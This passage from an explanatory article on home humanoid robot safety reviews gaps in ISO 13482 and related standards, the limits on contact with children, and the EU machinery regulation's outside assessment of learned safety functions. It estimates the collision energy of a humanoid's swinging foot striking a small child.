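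ISO directs makers of balancing home robots to ISO 13482, but the binding references in that standard's draft do not fill the gap. They omit ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, so they do not make the pain limits binding on service robots. They do include the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 for approach speeds, but the newest edition of that standard does not cover anyone under 14. A footnote rightly requires anyone who uses ISO 13855's data to consider whether they suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", but it leaves the decision to each manufacturer.

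ISO/WD 25874.2, a separate working draft from April 2026, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO acknowledges in the scope that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots. But the scope excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, so it is not yet clear how much the draft would affect home robots.

### Safety as a relationship

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety in a home depends on the people as well as the robot, because each changes how the other behaves. Factory designers can limit the task, the workspace and the people present, but a home normally has elderly residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter.

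Someone might, for example, start using a humanoid's arm as a handrail. A contact detector that makes the arm go limp when it senses an unexpected force would then let the person fall, even though every part of the layer works. No limit on speed or force would prevent this harm, which comes from the person's habit, but a maker could test for it by watching how older people use the robot.

Lee's second objection is about who decides whose walk or reaction counts as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee reports that the working groups do not systematically represent them. The standard has to pick a reference person, and the choice is easy to overlook because it appears as a speed or a percentile.

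Lee complains that the revision has no binding criteria or tests for hazards that arise from the interaction between person and robot, and leaves those questions to guidance or later editions. The article's introduction goes further, describing the revision as setting no limits and proposing no test methods. That broader claim is less convincing because the 2024 draft has verification sections for most hazards, a binding annex on the performance of safety functions, and an example of a braking test.

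Balance is a second gap in the standards for home humanoids, because ISO's planned standard for balancing robots covers only workplaces. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it may not be published before mid-2028.

### What a household can check

The 2025 factory standard requires an integrator to hand over the numbers behind the limits, which Hartmann and colleagues list. For contact between people and a force-limited robot, the handbook must state the effective masses, the contact areas and the body limits. For separation monitoring, it must state the stopping distances and the number of people the system allows for. It must also give each safety function's performance level and response time. A buyer could use these numbers to repeat the calculations above for their own family.

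That requirement does not cover a home humanoid. Its maker can advertise a low weight and a modest walking speed, which are useful for judging a fall but do not determine how hard an arm hits. To judge that, a household would need the effective mass of the hand with and without a load, the top speed of each limb, the grip force, and the time the robot takes to reach a stable stop.

Walking speed is an especially poor guide to how fast a robot's legs move. Each foot stands still for about half of every stride, so it must swing forward at roughly twice the speed of the body. If a robot walks at 1 meter per second and its foot, with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, strikes the 10-kilogram torso of a small child, the collision has about 4.6 joules of energy, nearly three times the adult limit for the chest. In June 2026 a humanoid accidentally kicked a child in the chest on camera, according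 to Ulanoff (2026), *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*. A cap on arm speed would not have slowed its leg.

Some makers are bringing in outside testers. LG Electronics plans to unveil a two-legged robot in the first quarter of 2027 and will check the safety of humanoids with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (전, 2026, *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다*). According to the headline, the checks are needed because robots move around, while appliances stay where people put them. Such tests will be most useful if they include child-sized dummies and fast approaches and the results are public.

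*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, and far fewer with standards or with ethical and social questions. Studies of collision avoidance can make a robot better at keeping a chosen distance, but people still have to decide what that distance should be.

### Learned safety functions under EU law

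Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. It takes effect in January 2027 and introduces a conformity assessment for safety functions that use AI, according to Humanoid Intel's *Are Humanoid Robots Safe?* (2026). Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess safety functions whose behavior is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning.

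This requirement gives makers a legal reason to prefer simple geometric layers, since a light curtain, a momentum observer or a fixed calculation on an occupancy map does not learn and so avoids it. The Neuromeka monitor might need outside assessment if a maker relied on it to stop the robot, and so might a glass detector that feeds a safety filter. The wording is open to dispute, because a network that no longer changes after training may not count as self-evolving. But a home robot's maker may well update its networks every few months, and would be wise to ask before relying on that reading.

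The draft of ISO 13482 contains an annex that maps its clauses to the new regulation. Under EU law, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The longer the revision takes, the longer makers of home robots will have to demonstrate safety case by case. Using a sensor that needs no training to trigger the final stop, as suggested for the Neuromeka monitor, would make safety easier to demonstrate. The stopping distance would still have to be long enough for a running child.
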